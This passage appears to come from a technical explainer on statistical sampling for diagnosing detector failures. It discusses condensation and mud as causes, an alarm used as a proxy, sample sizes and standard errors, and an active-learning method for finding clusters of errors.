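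The sample can also test whether the proxy stops mattering once the cause is known, which many of the earlier methods had to assume without checking. The engineer compares the failure rate with and without an alarm among frames in the same lens state. A difference too large to be sampling error might mean that moisture is also damaging the electronics. It might also mean that "condensation" is too coarse a label, because heavy condensation sets off the alarm more often and causes more failures than light mist. Recording the amount of water would help distinguish these two explanations.

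This test needs more data than the others. With 200 condensation frames in each alarm state, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the engineer could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 frames in each state. Finding no difference in a small sample is therefore only weak evidence of independence.

### Choosing the cases

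The simplest choice is a random sample, spread over many drives because consecutive frames are similar. With 1,000 independent frames and condensation on 40% of them, the estimated prevalence has a standard error of 1.5 points. Sampling separately from frames with and without an alarm, and weighting the results by how common each is in the log, can reduce this to 1.1 points. Using the proxy this way halves the number of frames to label for the same precision, and the estimate is still valid if the alarm has changed.

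Causes that the proxy can't detect will mostly be in frames that the alarm doesn't flag, so some of those frames should be labeled too. In the muddy target, 54% of the frames without an alarm have mud, so labeling even 20 of them would almost certainly reveal it. A rare cause takes more labels, because if none of 100 random frames has mud, it could still be present in about 3% of all frames.

If the engineer labels only failures, they can't tell how often the alarm or condensation occurs when the detector succeeds. Because failures are scarce and informative, the engineer can include extra ones, as long as the sample also contains successes and the analysis corrects for the different sampling rates.

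When the cause is unknown, the sample must be chosen to help find it. In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) choose unlabeled cases for annotators in rounds. After each round, a statistical model updates the estimated chance that each remaining case belongs to a cluster of errors. The next batch combines cases with a high estimated chance, which may confirm a suspected cluster, and cases unlike one another, which may reveal a new one. The user decides what counts as similar and how many errors make a cluster. Because this procedure selects for errors, estimating a cluster's failure rate requires a separate random sample from that cluster.
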